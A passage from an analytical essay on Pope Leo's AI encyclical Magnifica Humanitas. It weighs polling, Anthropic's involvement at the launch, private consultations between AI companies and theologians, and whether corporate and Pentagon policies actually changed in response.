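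Ipsos reported its results by country, not by religion. Opposition was highest in Sweden (76 per cent), where most people are secular or Lutheran, and in mostly Muslim Turkey (73 per cent). Catholic teaching can hardly explain either figure. Pollsters would need to have asked Catholics the same question before and after May 2026 to find out whether Leo has changed their minds.

A 2025 survey found that most Americans wanted work on superhuman AI banned or suspended, but it covered only the most advanced systems. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. People can hold that view because they fear job losses, deepfakes or extinction, so legislators cannot tell from the poll which kind of slowing people want.

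### Praise, consultation and changed policy among companies

Companies have readily offered praise. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke beside Pope Leo at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. He thanked Leo and admitted that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing" (The Spokesman-Review, *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control*, 2026). He named commercial and geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition, and asked for "earnest, thoughtful critics" outside the industry.

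Some observers thought the Vatican had given Anthropic more than it received in return. The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion within days of the launch and filed on 1 June to sell shares to the public. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who also spoke at the launch, wrote that some people welcomed Olah's presence as serious engagement, while others feared that the Vatican was being naive about corporate influence. Investors already knew about Anthropic, so the timing is weak evidence that the encyclical helped the company. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) also points out that the encyclical criticises companies like Anthropic, which would be surprising if the company had shaped it.

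AI companies have often consulted religious figures, but mostly in private. Executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI attended a Vatican conference on children and AI in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*. Anthropic has met scholars of several religions since April 2026 under temporary confidentiality agreements, according to The Blaze's *They begged the pope to treat their AI like a person* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that draws on New York Times reporting. Much of the discussion at these meetings was about whether Claude is more than software. Camosy, who had defended Anthropic in court, attended and left more certain that Claude has no significant moral status.

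A company may consult theologians because it wants their advice or because it wants to be seen consulting them. Because these meetings are secret, outsiders can judge the company's motive only by what it does afterwards.

Some investors do not want to consult religious leaders about AI. In November 2025, Pope Leo wrote on X that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking picture, which he later deleted. He had given a more serious reason for his hostility in a 2023 manifesto, where he argued that slowing AI leads to preventable deaths and called such deaths "a form of murder". This is a stronger version of Bostrom's argument about delay, but Andreessen does not calculate, as Bostrom does, when a safer launch would justify the wait.

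Praise and consultation are much more common than changes in policy. The best example of a change concerns Claude's character. Catholic theologians advised on the document that guides its moral conduct, according to CzechCrunch's *Nečekané spojenectví. Anthropic usedl vedle papeže, aby společně zkrotili umělou inteligenci*. In meetings with Anthropic's engineers, Church experts had suggested teaching AI something like confession, because the internet contains little forgiveness and a model that learns from it may refuse to admit mistakes. This might make a model more honest, but it does not directly affect weapons or the pace of development.

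Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already excluded autonomous warfare in March 2025, two months before Pope Leo's election, and Amodei defended the limit on grounds of reliability. The company's refusal was therefore probably not an act of obedience to the pope. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 also had a more direct cause in the attack on Hugging Face, which their executives cited.

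The American government's policy also differs from its words. Vance had endorsed Leo's rule about machines, but the Pentagon kept its January strategy and continued to fight in court against a supplier that had tried to include part of that rule in a contract.
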